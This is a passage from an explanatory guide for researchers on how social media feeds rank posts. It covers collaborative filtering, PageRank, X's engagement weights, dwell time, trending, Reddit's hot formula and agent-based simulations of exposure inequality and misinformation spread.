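**predicted interest = (user's factor 1 × post's factor 1) + (user's factor 2 × post's factor 2) + …**

Suppose there are two factors, with invented values. Ana has 0.9 and 0.1, the recipe has 0.8 and 0.2, and the match has 0.2 and 0.9. Ana's predicted interest is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 in the recipe and 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27 in the match. In practice, the computer starts with random values, compares its predictions with the likes in the table, and adjusts the values to reduce the error.

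This version can capture indirect connections. Ana and Dev have no likes in common, so their cosine similarity is zero, but the factors can reflect that both share likes with Cara. However, the factors have no labels. A researcher may guess that the first represents local politics, but the calculation has no such category, and a second run can produce different numbers. This makes the treatment harder to describe exactly than a rule that counts shared likes.

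Blank cells are also hard to interpret. Ana may not have clicked "like" on the post about the match because football bores her, or because she never saw it. A model trained only on likes could reduce its error to zero by predicting that everyone likes everything, so it has to treat at least some blanks as weak evidence of a lack of interest. But which posts users saw depends on how the platform ranked them before, so a collaborative filter trained on data from an engagement-based feed carries some of the effects of that feed's ranking into the new experiment.

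Twitter's SimClusters system used a method from this family. Bachini writes in a blog post that it used a custom form of matrix factorisation to find communities around influential users. Bekavac and Mayer found that SimClusters sorted some 20 million accounts into about 145,000 communities, and that X used the resulting similarity scores to retrieve and rank posts.

### New users and new posts

Collaborative filtering cannot rank posts for Eva or recommend the dog photo to anyone. Eva has not liked any posts, so the similarity formula divides zero by zero. Nobody has liked the dog photo, so no user's similarity counts towards its score, and it cannot get likes until somebody sees it. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

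The lack of ratings for new items is a bigger problem for feeds than for film services. A film service can wait months for ratings of a new title, because people will still want to watch it. Posts go out of date within hours, and X's 2025 code removed every post older than 48 hours before scoring. The same code fetched one of its SimClusters similarity scores only for posts that already had at least nine likes, so a feed that relied on that score alone could not recommend a post until it had gained nine likes some other way.

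PageRank can score a new post immediately by giving it its author's score, but it handles new accounts poorly. An account without followers has the lowest possible score, like account 1 in the example, and personalised PageRank has few links to use when a new user follows almost nobody. Gupta and colleagues report that this made it very difficult to make good suggestions for new Twitter users. Twitter gave newcomers priority in the queue for recommendations and built separate algorithms that responded immediately. For example, if a user had just followed two accounts, the system could start the random walk from the user and both of those accounts.

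When collaborative filtering has too few likes to rank posts, the usual solution is to fill part of the feed with the newest posts or random ones. The feed then mixes two ranking methods, and in a short experiment with few likes, the substitute method could supply most of what participants see. Researchers should report what share of each feed came from the substitute, and they can reduce that share by collecting likes on a common set of posts before the experiment starts.

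### How popular posts take over

Collaborative filtering can indirectly favour popular posts, because each person who likes a post can add to its score. If another person is added to the table and likes the same two posts as Cara, the bus strike and the football match, their similarity to Ana is 0.50. This raises the match's user-based score from 0.50 to 1.00, above the recipe's 0.82. Two people who are moderately similar to Ana now outweigh one who is very similar to her. On a large platform, thousands of moderately similar people can like a popular post.

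Once the match appears in more feeds, it collects more likes, which connect it to more users. Lucherini and colleagues note that a bias towards popular items can make users' behaviour more alike and concentrate attention on a few creators.

The strength of the effect depends on the version of collaborative filtering and on how users behave. Item-based filtering still recommends the recipe after the newcomer arrives, by 1.21 to 0.58, because its formula divides by the square root of each post's total likes, which discounts popular posts. User-based filtering would also keep the recipe first if it used only the most similar user. Morini and colleagues describe popularity bias as a known feature of collaborative filtering, but in their simulation, where users reacted to posts at random, nearly all posts stayed in circulation.

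PageRank directs attention to accounts rather than individual posts. A dull post by a well-followed author outranks an excellent one by an unknown author, regardless of how many likes either receives. Under collaborative filtering, the unknown author's post can spread widely if the right people like it early.

### Follow graphs, likes and what a comparison can separate

PageRank can run on follows alone and collaborative filtering on likes alone, so the available data limit which one researchers can use. On a mock platform where participants follow nobody, PageRank gives every account the same score, and the tie-breaking rule determines the order of the whole feed. An archive that records follows but not likes can be used to study PageRank but not the usual form of collaborative filtering. PageRank also needs data on most of the network, because scores calculated from the follows among 500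 participants may bear little relation to those accounts' scores on the full platform.

The two methods also respond to users at different speeds. With collaborative filtering, a like can change the next feed a participant sees, so the experimental treatment keeps changing as participants use the site. PageRank scores change only when people follow or unfollow accounts, and a researcher can keep them fixed throughout a study by using one snapshot of the follow graph. PageRank is therefore useful for testing a feed that does not respond to engagement, provided that participants' new follows do not change which posts are available to rank.

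Comparing the two feeds directly changes both the data and the formula. If a PageRank feed turns out calmer than a collaborative one, the reason could be that follows are better evidence than likes or that random walks use evidence better. The two formulas are similar. Goel's slides describe SALSA as personalised PageRank on a graph that links people to the accounts they follow, and the same walk can run on a graph that links people to the posts they like. A walk that starts at Ana in the original table moves to a post she liked, then to a person who liked it, then to one of that person's likes. It has a 14 per cent chance of ending at the recipe and an 8 per cent chance of ending at the match, which is the same order that collaborative filtering gave. Adding this third feed would let a researcher compare follows with likes using the same random walk, and then compare the random walk with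 collaborative filtering using the same likes.

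## How engagement, dwell time and trending topics enter the ranking

The four methods rely on engagement (likes and comments) to different degrees. In their usual form, none of them uses dwell time (how long people look at a post) or trending (whether interest in its subject is rising). Researchers can add or leave out each of these three signals separately.

### Engagement as a weighted sum

Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute defines engagement as any score based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. A company may want advertising revenue or users who will still be around next year, but it can't trace either result to showing one person one post. It can see within seconds whether that person liked the post, so it uses engagement as a proxy.

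The actions a company values depend partly on how it sells advertising. In a framework published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Edelson explains that YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers per view, which rewards longer sessions. Facebook and X more often charge for actions such as clicking a link, which rewards active use.

Engagement-based ranking scores each post the way X's For You feed does, by weighting a model's predictions of what the viewer will do and adding them up:

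**score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)**

This formula adds up interactions that may happen next, whereas EdgeRank adds up past ones. A post with no likes can therefore still rank first.

Twitter published a set of weights in 2023, which Piccardi and Saveski (2025) reproduce in *Social Media Feed Ranking Algorithms*, a tutorial for researchers. X released its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and has changed some of them since. The newest values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026 by Mick, an X user who goes through each code release.

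| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 (August value); 20 between users who follow each other |
| Copy the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Open the post and stay | 10.0 (at least 2 minutes) | 0.385 (at least 10 seconds) |
| Choose "not interested" | −74.0 (one prediction that also covered mutes and blocks) | −55.72 |
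| Report | −369.0 | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the probability of the action, so an unlikely action can have a large weight but still have little influence on the score. The web page *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes Twitter's explanation that it first set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally on average, which gave rare actions high weights. Under the 2023 values, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report subtracts 0.37 from a post's score, enough to cancel a 74 per cent chance of a like. Twitter later adjusted the initial weights to "optimize for platform metrics", so the adjusted values also reflect what the company wanted more of.

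As with EdgeRank, only the ratios between weights affect the order. Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 in August to about 79 in December. Mick reports that the penalty itself grew from 43.2 to 55.72 points, but the weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. That rise also reduced Antipov's headline figure, that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like, to 28 by December.

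Changing the weights can reorder a feed even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the model predicts a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply for a holiday photo, and 5 per cent and 2 per cent for a post about a new tax. Counting only these two actions, the 2023 weights score the photo at 0.235 and the tax post at 0.295. Li and Gao (2026) note in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5 in X's August 2026 weights. With that change, the photo scores 0.150 and the tax post 0.125, so the photo comes first. A study that claims to reproduce "X's ranking" therefore needs to give the date of the weights it used.

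### What a weighted sum treats as interchangeable

Adding the predictions together lets one kind of engagement make up for another. Under the 2023 weights, a gain of 27 percentage points in like probability offsets a loss of one percentage point in reply probability. Li and Gao call this property "engagement fungibility". Changing the weights can change this ratio, but any weighted sum with positive weights on both actions lets one offset the other.

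Li and Gao object to combining engagement into a weighted sum because they regard likes and reposts as fast reactions, which take one click and often no reading, and replies and quotes as slower responses that require some thought. Using posts about the 2024 US election, they compared those with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility websites, against 46.4 per cent for posts linking to high-credibility ones. In a weighted sum, likes and reposts can make up for the low-credibility posts' fewer replies.

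One proposal is to multiply the weighted sum by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks when a post's predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. A post likely to attract many likes but hardly any replies would then lose most of its score. The gate gives researchers a second thing to vary, since they can keep the weights fixed and change how the formula combines them. Its weak point is the assumption that replies show thought. People can type an insult quickly, so the gate could also reward posts that start fights. Researchers who test it should read a sample of the replies before treating them as a sign of quality.

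### How far to trust published weights

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 code depended on a model, service, list or setting that the company had not released. For example, the code multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer did not follow its author, but X's live system could replace that default with another value. The August 2026 release filled some of these gaps. According to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the release included the parameters that weight different signals, and people outside the company can run some of the ranking systems themselves.

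Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In December, X's code contained labels for posts that push people to reply, and X said in its description that predicted replies to such posts would not count towards their ranking. Mick found that most of the code for this rule was switched on, but the final switch was missing from the public code. Researchers can use the published weights to define a treatment exactly, but the weights are much weaker evidence of what people on X saw in a particular week.

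The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter's high weight on negative feedback lets users improve their feeds by marking posts they don't want. A mock platform with only a "like" button lacks this option, so its engagement-based feed may serve participants worse than the commercial feed it imitates.

### Why platforms measure dwell time

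Most views of a post do not lead to a like or a reply. In Li and Gao's collection of 40 million posts, the average post had 2,108 views and 39 likes, or fewer than two likes per hundred views. The median post had no replies, reposts or quotes. Dwell time gives a platform some information about views that lead to no such response, including those by people who never respond to posts.

Clicks turned out to be a poor guide to what people wanted to watch. YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012. Narayanan reports in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this led to clickbait thumbnails, including sexualised images, and that YouTube switched to watch time in response. A viewer who clicks on a video and leaves after a minute adds only one minute to its watch time.

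Several rankings now use dwell time directly. Piccardi and Saveski list time spent viewing a post as one of the four main kinds of prediction in Facebook's feed. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a walkthrough of the code X released in May 2026, describes two dwell predictions for each post, one of whether the viewer will stop and one of how many milliseconds they will stay.

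### How platforms measure it

Dwell time is easiest to measure when only one post is on screen. TikTok shows a single video until the user swipes, so the time between swipes is the viewing time. Edelson's framework describes this design as a way to get very detailed feedback on every video.

A scrolling feed can show parts of two or three posts at once. The app can log when each post enters and leaves the screen, but measuring dwell time also requires rules for how much of a post must be visible before timing starts, whether two visible posts are both credited with the same seconds, and when to stop timing if the user has put the phone down. Researchers who build a mock platform set these rules themselves. They should report them, because a rule that credits every visible post will favour short posts that share the screen with interesting ones.

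Ranking videos by viewing time can produce a different order from ranking them by completion, the share of each video watched. Suppose a user watches all of a 10-second video and half of a 60-second one. The longer video ranks first by viewing time (30 seconds against 10), but the shorter one ranks first by completion (100 per cent against 50). TikTok's documentation describes watching to the end as a strong signal. Narayanan suggests that this may be why videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate the platform after it stopped limiting video length.

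### What a long look means

Dwell time measures how long someone looked at a post but not why. A user might spend 40 seconds on a post because the story is gripping, the chart is confusing, or the photograph of an injury is hard to look away from. A ranking method that treats all three as interest will show that user more confusing charts and more injuries. People can also read an angry post closely without wanting another one, and audits have found that Twitter's feed amplified anger.

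A short dwell time is also ambiguous, because someone can read a weather warning in two seconds, find it useful and move on. Ranking by dwell time would push such warnings below posts that take longer to understand.

Users also have less control over dwell time than over likes. A person who doesn't want to encourage a post can decline to like it, but has usually looked at it for several seconds before deciding.

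Platforms can reduce the ambiguity by combining dwell time with another signal. According to Edelson's framework, YouTube aims for "valued watchtime", which combines a prediction of how long someone will watch with a judgement of how much they will value the video. The most direct check would be to ask people after each post, but Edelson and colleagues know of no platform that does so. On a mock platform, researchers can ask participants why they stopped at a few randomly chosen posts. If many say they were confused or upset, the researchers should not report longer dwell time as greater satisfaction.

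### Popular, viral and trending

A topic's popularity is its total number of mentions, while a topic is trending when its mentions rise above their usual level. Suppose people mention a football club a steady 10,000 times an hour, while mentions of a local bridge jump from 20 an hour to 2,000 after it closes. The club is still five times as popular, but the bridge is trending because its mentions have increased a hundredfold. A researcher who calculates trends has to choose how many hours to use when measuring the usual level and how many mentions a topic needs before it counts. Without a minimum, a topic that goes from one mention an hour to 100 would tie with the bridge.

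Trending topics are harder to include in a ranking than trending posts because a topic spans many posts. The researcher first needs a way to identify posts about the topic, such as a keyword or hashtag. A simple method then multiplies those posts' scores by a fixed factor while the topic is trending. This can raise a post that nobody has interacted with, whereas a method that boosts only trending posts would not.

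A post can be popular without being viral. Narayanan uses "viral" for posts that spread from person to person, not for posts that a famous account broadcasts to its followers. Researchers measure this by drawing a tree of who reshared the post from whom and averaging the number of steps between pairs of users. If everyone reshares directly from the author, the average stays below two, even for a post with a million reshares.

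Popularity can affect a feed's ranking indirectly through an engagement model. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* gives the example of a post that has 100 likes when one user opens the app and 500 when another opens it two hours later. The model uses the like count as an input, so its predictions for the two users may differ even if they have the same tastes.

### Reddit's "hot" formula

Reddit, a site where users vote posts up or down, used a formula that combines popularity with recency and gives everyone the same order. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is

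**hot score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + posting time in seconds ÷ 45,000**

The logarithm rises by one each time the net votes increase tenfold. The time term rises by one every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. Ten times the votes therefore offsets 12.5 hours of age, so a post from midnight with 100 net votes ties with one from 12.30 that afternoon with 10. Early votes matter most, since going from 1 vote to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100.

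Newer posts overtake older ones in the hot ranking because they start with a higher time term, not because the older posts' scores fall. The resulting order is the same as if each post's votes lost half their value every 3 hours and 46 minutes. Because this decay is exponential, two posts swap places only when somebody votes, as with the exponential version of EdgeRank.

The hot formula uses the time a post was published but not the times of its votes, so despite its name it does not detect a sudden rise. Two posts published at noon that each have 50 net votes at 6 p.m. will tie, even if one collected all its votes before 1 p.m. and the other collected them in the last ten minutes.

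In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) adapted the formula to rank posts in an artificial social network, replacing votes with comments and 45,000 with 800. They also added random noise so that the simulated users would not all see the same feed and concentrate on the same posts. Two users can therefore see posts in different orders, even though the formula doesn't account for their tastes.

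### One feed, eight orders

Suppose a user has four posts in the candidate pool.

| Post | Age | Affinity with author | Likes | Comments | Interactions in the last hour | Expected dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 seconds |
| B | 2 hours | 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 seconds |
| C | 5 hours | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 3 seconds |
| D | 10 hours | 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 40 seconds |

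For EdgeRank, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 3. The formula multiplies the weight of each interaction by the viewer's affinity with the post's author, then divides the total by the post's age. Post B scores 0.9 × (4 + 2 × 3) ÷ 2, or 4.5. Post C scores 3.2, D scores 0.6 and A scores 0.4. Counting publication as an extra interaction would not change this order.

The follow graph and the table of likes would be too large to show here, so the PageRank and collaborative-filtering orders are assumed. The hot formula counts each like or comment as one vote.

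| Ranking method or signal | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based ranking | A | B | C | D |
| EdgeRank | B | C | D | A |
| Author's PageRank | D | C | A | B |
| Collaborative filtering | C | A | D | B |
| Popularity ranking | C | D | B | A |
| Hot formula | C | B | D | A |
| Interactions in the last hour | C | B | A | D |
| Expected dwell time | D | B | A | C |

All eight orders are different, and every post comes first in at least one of them. Post A comes first only when posts are ranked by newness alone. Post C comes first in four of the orders but last by dwell time, as a joke might if thousands of people liked it after a glance.

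Some of these differences would disappear in an experiment where users read only the top two posts. EdgeRank, the hot formula and ranking by interactions in the last hour would all show B and C, while popularity ranking and PageRank would both show C and D. Researchers who compared two methods from the same group would find almost no difference in what people saw, and could wrongly conclude that the ranking method doesn't matter. They can check for this before recruiting anyone by running each method on the same candidate pool and counting how many of the top posts the methods share.

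Small changes to the settings can also reverse a result. If the viewer's affinity with C's author were 0.15 instead of 0.1, C would score 4.8 under EdgeRank and move above B. The ranking by dwell time also depends on how dwell is measured. If D is a long text that takes a minute to read and B is a caption that takes eight seconds, the viewer is likely to finish B but not D, so ranking by completion would put B first.

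Which post is trending also depends on how trending is measured. Post C had the most interactions in the last hour, with 10, though it had averaged 27.5 an hour before that. If trending means growth, post B ranks first because its interactions doubled from 2 to 4.

Engagement-based ranking is not in the list because it needs predictions about this viewer, and the counts in the example describe what other people have done. The comparison below includes it and covers the usual version of each method. Researchers can change many of the entries. For instance, collaborative filtering can learn from dwell times instead of likes, and PageRank can run on a graph of interactions. Engagement also indirectly affects a chronological feed if the feed includes reposts.

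| Method | Engagement | Dwell time | Trending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based ranking | Ignored | Ignored | Used indirectly: a rising topic produces more new posts |
| EdgeRank | Used directly | Ignored | Used indirectly: recent interactions raise the score |
| PageRank | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Collaborative filtering | Used directly | Ignored | Used indirectly: a burst of likes links a post to more users |
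| Popularity ranking | Used directly | Ignored | Used indirectly: a burst adds to the total |
| Hot formula | Used directly | Ignored | Used indirectly: a burst of votes raises the score |
| Engagement-based ranking, as on X | Used directly | Used directly | Used indirectly: current like counts affect the predictions |

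## Simulations with rule-following agents

In an agent-based simulation, many simulated users, called agents, act and affect one another. Rule-following agents do only what the researcher specifies, such as reading twelve posts and reacting to one at random. Simulation avoids spillover between ranking methods and also lets the researcher count the posts that never appeared in anyone's feed, which outsiders can seldom do on a live platform.

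Researchers can build simulations with existing software. Lucherini and colleagues released T-RECS as an open-source Python package. A newer program, YSocial, simulates a whole platform like X, Mastodon or Bluesky. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes one component that stores posts and builds feeds and another that controls what each agent does. YSocial can give all agents the same ranking method or assign them different ones. Assigning different methods resembles a platform's own product tests, but it also brings back spillover. YSocial can also let a language model make the agents' decisions, but Morini and colleagues switched this feature off when they used the program to compare six ranking methods.

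### Six feeds for identical users

Morini and colleagues simulate 1,000 agents over 30 days in hourly rounds. An active agent posts 30 per cent of the time, comments 50 per cent and reacts 20 per cent. To comment or react, the agent receives a feed of 12 posts and picks one at random. Comments also count as posts and can appear in later feeds.

All agents follow the same rules, and no post is better than any other. Agents differ only in their place in a fixed network, where the average agent has about 20 connections and the best-connected has 182. If some posts or creators receive far more exposure than others, the cause must be the ranking method, the network or chance. Running each method ten times shows how much chance matters.

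Three of the feeds draw on posts from the whole site and sort them by time, by popularity or by user-based collaborative filtering. Two others put followed accounts first and sort by time or popularity. The sixth feed combines several signals.

### The Gini coefficient

Researchers often measure inequality of exposure with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income. It is 0 when every post receives the same exposure and approaches 1 when one post out of many receives all the exposure.

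**Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs of posts ÷ (number of posts × total exposures)**

Suppose four posts appear in feeds 0, 0, 2 and 8 times. The six pairs differ by 0, 2, 8, 2, 8 and 6, which add up to 26. Dividing by 4 posts × 10 appearances gives a Gini of 0.65. Leaving out the two unseen posts would reduce it to 0.30. Morini and colleagues include unseen posts and also report coverage, the share of posts or creators that appeared in at least one feed.

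| Ranking method | Posts shown | Gini for posts | Creators shown | Gini for creators | Early engagement and later exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, whole site | 38.5% | 0.68 | 99.6% | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Popularity, whole site | 1.8% | 0.99 | 29.2% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.4% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Time-based, followed accounts first | 93.1% | 0.57 | 100% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
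| Popularity, followed accounts first | 74.3% | 0.84 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Combined signals | 97.6% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The last column is a correlation, averaged over the 36 hours during which a post could appear in feeds. A value of 1 means the posts with the most engagement so far also received the most exposure afterwards, and 0 means the two were unrelated. The researchers left out the site-wide chronological feed because its posts disappear too quickly for the measure to work.

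### How random reactions produce hits

Under site-wide popularity ranking, fewer than 2% of posts reached anyone, and more than two-thirds of creators never appeared in a feed. The correlation between early engagement and later exposure reached 0.98 within two hours of posting. This happened even though the agents picked posts at random.

The ranking rule explains the result. An agent has a one-in-twelve chance of choosing any given post in a 12-place feed and no chance of choosing one outside it. Each interaction helps a post keep its place, where it can collect more. The most-liked posts were early and lucky, so a high like count in a simulation like this is not evidence of quality.

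Collaborative filtering had the opposite effect because each agent received recommendations from a different group of 50 similar users. Agents also reacted at random, so there were no shared tastes to produce the filter's usual bias towards popular posts. Agents who had not yet liked anything received random posts, which also helped spread exposure. Morini and colleagues therefore present the 99.4 per cent as a property of their controlled setting, not as a prediction for a deployed platform.

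Putting followed accounts first let many more posts circulate under both popularity and time-based ranking, because each post competed with fewer others. Under popularity ranking, however, it also favoured well-connected creators. The best-connected 5 per cent reached about 40 percentage points more of the population than they did when posts from followed accounts were shown first in time order. Site-wide popularity ranking had no such bias, since the top-ranked posts could come from anywhere in the network.

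This happens because a creator with 182 connections competes in 182 local pools, and a reaction gained in one raises the post in all the others. When Morini and colleagues replaced the network with a random one without such hubs, the Gini coefficient for creators under this feed fell from 0.73 to 0.51. A researcher who tests popularity ranking on a mock platform where everyone has a similar number of followers could therefore miss much of its effect on creators.

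### The closest relative of EdgeRank

None of the six feeds uses EdgeRank, but the combined feed, which Morini and colleagues call a linear ranker, shares two of its three ingredients. Its score simplifies to

**score = 0.28 × recency + 0.25 if the viewer follows the author + 0.19 × affinity + 0.16 × topic match + 0.08 × similar users' follows**

Affinity grows with the number of the author's posts that the viewer has liked. Unlike EdgeRank, the formula has no weights for different types of interaction, and it does not count a post's own likes and comments. Popularity matters only earlier, when it helps determine which posts enter the candidate pool.

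Adding the signals instead of multiplying them also gives strangers' posts a better chance than they have under EdgeRank. A brand-new post by a stranger scores at least 0.28. If the other signals are equal, a post by a followed author falls behind a stranger's brand-new post after about 22 hours.

This feed showed 97.6 per cent of posts to at least one agent and spread exposure more evenly across posts than the chronological feed with followed accounts first. Exposure was slightly less even across creators, with a Gini coefficient of 0.43 against 0.37. Well-connected creators gained a somewhat larger share of exposures without reaching more agents, so some agents must have seen their posts more often. EdgeRank's affinity loop would produce that pattern, but the loop is probably weaker here than among real friends because an agent is no more likely to react to a friend's post than to a stranger's.

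### How the settings change the results

Morini and colleagues repeated the comparison with different feed sizes, durations and populations. The broad contrast between popularity ranking and collaborative filtering remained, but many of the figures changed. Doubling the feed size to 24 places raised the coverage of the site-wide chronological feed from 38.5 to about 76 per cent. Increasing the population to 10,000 instead cut coverage to 3.9 per cent, because there were ten times as many posts but feeds were the same length.

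Some comparisons between methods also depended on how long the simulation ran. After 30 days, site-wide popularity ranking had spread exposure less evenly among creators than the follower-based version had. By day 90 the order had reversed, because new winners had kept appearing and two-thirds of creators had been shown at least once.

The follower-based popularity feed also lost much of its variety in the larger population. The average correlation between early engagement and later exposure rose from 0.62 to 0.97, almost as high as in the site-wide version. However, the researchers kept network density constant, so the average agent's connections grew from about 20 to 198. People do not usually follow ten times as many accounts when their platform grows tenfold, so the result may reflect the number of accounts followed more than the size of the platform.

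### Four platform structures

The agents in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* are more selective. Each post's quality ranges from −1 (misleading) to +1 (informative and factual). An agent reshares a post only if its quality exceeds that agent's own minimum standard and the agent finds it appealing or meaningful enough to share.

The simulation places 10,000 agents in four structures. In the Reddit-like structure, users see posts through communities they join. The Facebook-like structure combines friends, groups and pages, and the Twitter-like one is a network of follows. In the TikTok-like structure, every post can reach every user. The simulation runs each structure once with time-based ranking and once with popularity ranking. The paper calls its popularity ranking "Hot", but unlike Reddit's hot formula, it sorts posts by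 number of reshares and ignores their age.

| Structure | Posts anyone saw: time-based | Posts anyone saw: popularity | Average quality seen: time-based | Average quality seen: popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facebook-like | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Twitter-like | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.38 | 0.03 |

In the Facebook-like and Twitter-like structures, popularity ranking showed fewer but slightly better posts. A post had to satisfy a chain of agents before it could spread, so its reshare count roughly measured its quality.

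Under popularity ranking in the TikTok-like structure, the first posts reached everyone's ten-place feed almost at once and began to collect reshares. Later posts started with no reshares and could not displace them. Among posts seen by at least one agent, the typical post reached 4,563 agents under popularity ranking and about 10 under time-based ranking. Nearly all of the widely seen posts under popularity ranking came from the earliest steps of the simulation.

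The average quality of 0.03 under popularity ranking is close to what random selection would produce, because the agents' posts have an average quality of zero. It therefore does not show that the ranking favored bad posts. Across ten runs, average quality ranged from −0.24 to +0.44, depending on which posts happened to come first. A time decay might have kept early popular posts from staying at the top, but the study did not test one.

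The Reddit-like result is weaker evidence. The paper concludes that communities act as a gate that suppresses the effect of ranking, but its Reddit-like network had only 2,000 links between 10,000 users and 100 communities, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no community. Ranking can make a difference in this model only when there are more posts than a feed can show. With so few memberships, most feeds were probably never full, and a network with more memberships could give a different result.

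In both simulations, popularity ranking concentrated exposure far more when it ranked posts from everyone than when a follow network limited the candidate pool. A study that compares popularity ranking with a chronological feed should therefore report how it built the pool, since the same formula can have a modest effect with one pool and an overwhelming effect with another.

### Misinformation under five recommenders

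Popularity ranking does much worse in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025). The simulation has 200 agents, of whom 90 per cent are ordinary users, 7 per cent are bots and 3 per cent are influencers. It starts with 400 news items, a tenth of them false, and runs for 600 steps. At each step, the recommender offers every agent ten items.

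The model uses terms from epidemiology. An agent becomes "exposed" when a false item appears in its feed and "infected" when it engages with one. After 40 steps the agent may recover, depending on what its feed contains by then. The infection rate is the share of agents infected, averaged here over the simulation.

| Recommender | Average infection rate |
|---|---|
| Content-based | 26.3% |
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 26.7% |
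| User-based collaborative filtering | 39.8% |
| Random | 40.5% |
| Popularity | 47.6% |

The content-based recommender, which matches the topics of items to each agent's interests, did about as well as item-based collaborative filtering. User-based collaborative filtering was hardly better than random selection. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that user-based filtering groups naive agents together and passes false items among them, while item-based filtering learns over time to separate good items from bad. They did not test either explanation. The result for item-based filtering contradicts an earlier study by Pathak and colleagues, in which both versions of collaborative filtering tended to recommend more misinformation.

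The comparison did not include a chronological feed, so the infection rates cannot show whether popularity ranking is worse than newest-first. The rates also depend on the proportions of bots, influencers, followers and misinformation, which Jakobsen and colleagues say they set "based on our own perception" of social media. They ran the experiment five times, which reduces the influence of chance but does not test whether other proportions would change the order of the recommenders.

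### Who likes what

Popularity ranking slightly improved quality in the Facebook-like and Twitter-like simulations but spread misinformation in the simulation by Jakobsen and colleagues. The two models are built on opposite assumptions about what gets reactions.

In the platform-structure model, agents' minimum standards are spread evenly between −1 and +1. A post of quality 0.8 therefore meets the standards of 90 per cent of agents, while one of quality −0.8 meets those of only 10 per cent. Because the model's rules give better posts more reshares, a method that promotes reshared posts also promotes quality.

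In the model by Jakobsen and colleagues, a real item starts with an engagement score of 1.0 and a false one with 1.5. An agent decides whether to share an item by multiplying this score by the item's match with the agent's interests and by a credibility factor, so a new false item scores 50 per cent higher than a new real one if the other two factors are equal. Bots widen the gap because they are especially likely to share misinformation. Popularity ranking then promotes false items because the model has made them more popular.

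In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, reactions are random and popularity ranking promotes posts that get lucky. The same ranking method thus favours good posts, false ones or early ones, depending on the rule the researcher chose for human behaviour. These results show how popularity ranking affects posts under a given pattern of reactions, but not which pattern real users follow.

Data from X offer only partial support for either of the first two assumptions. Li and Gao found that posts linking to high-credibility websites drew more total engagement than posts linking to low-credibility ones. That counts against a general advantage for false news, but established news outlets also have larger audiences, so their higher totals do not prove that users prefer accurate posts. Researchers can test how much the assumption matters by running every ranking method under several reaction rules,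 including one that favours quality and one that favours falsehood. If the order of the methods changes from one rule to another, the result depends on the reaction rule as well as the ranking method.

### Changing X's formula and nothing else

Li and Gao estimated their users' reactions by training a smaller version of X's 2023 ranking model on posts about the 2024 US election. The model predicted the chance that a post would receive a reply, repost, like or quote. They then used different formulas to score the same set of posts, 2,500 linking to low-credibility websites and 2,500 linking to high-credibility ones. Each post received exposure in proportion to its score, and the predicted reactions determined how much engagement that exposure produced. Because the posts, users and predictions stayed the same, only the formula could cause a systematic difference.

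The proposed gate cuts the score of posts for which the model predicts few replies and quotes. With a strict threshold, it reduced the share of exposure going to low-credibility posts by 8.1 per cent and raised the high-credibility share by 6.4 per cent. Changing the weights in the ordinary weighted sum was much less reliable. Exposure moved towards low-credibility posts under 74.3 per cent of the 2,083 sets of weights. Counting only replies and quotes achieved 6.9 per cent of the gate's effect, and the weights that X published in August 2026 made no detectable difference.

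One set of weights, which ranked posts only by their predicted quotes, achieved about three-quarters of the gate's effect, but it would have produced a very different feed. Among weights that left X's order almost unchanged, the best achieved about a quarter. Reweighting is therefore a poor remedy for a platform that wants to keep its feed much as it is, though it may work for one that accepts a larger change.

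On X, low-credibility posts had received about a third as many views, on average, as high-credibility ones, and the simulation produced a similar ratio. The gate reduced the low-credibility posts' exposure further, although Li and Gao describe it as narrowing a gap between the two groups.

The labels also apply to websites rather than individual claims. When Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 of the posts for misleading claims, the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. A check using Community Notes, the fact-checks written by X's users, gave a result in the same direction. The gate therefore acts on an engagement pattern that is more common among low-credibility sources, rather than detecting falsehoods.

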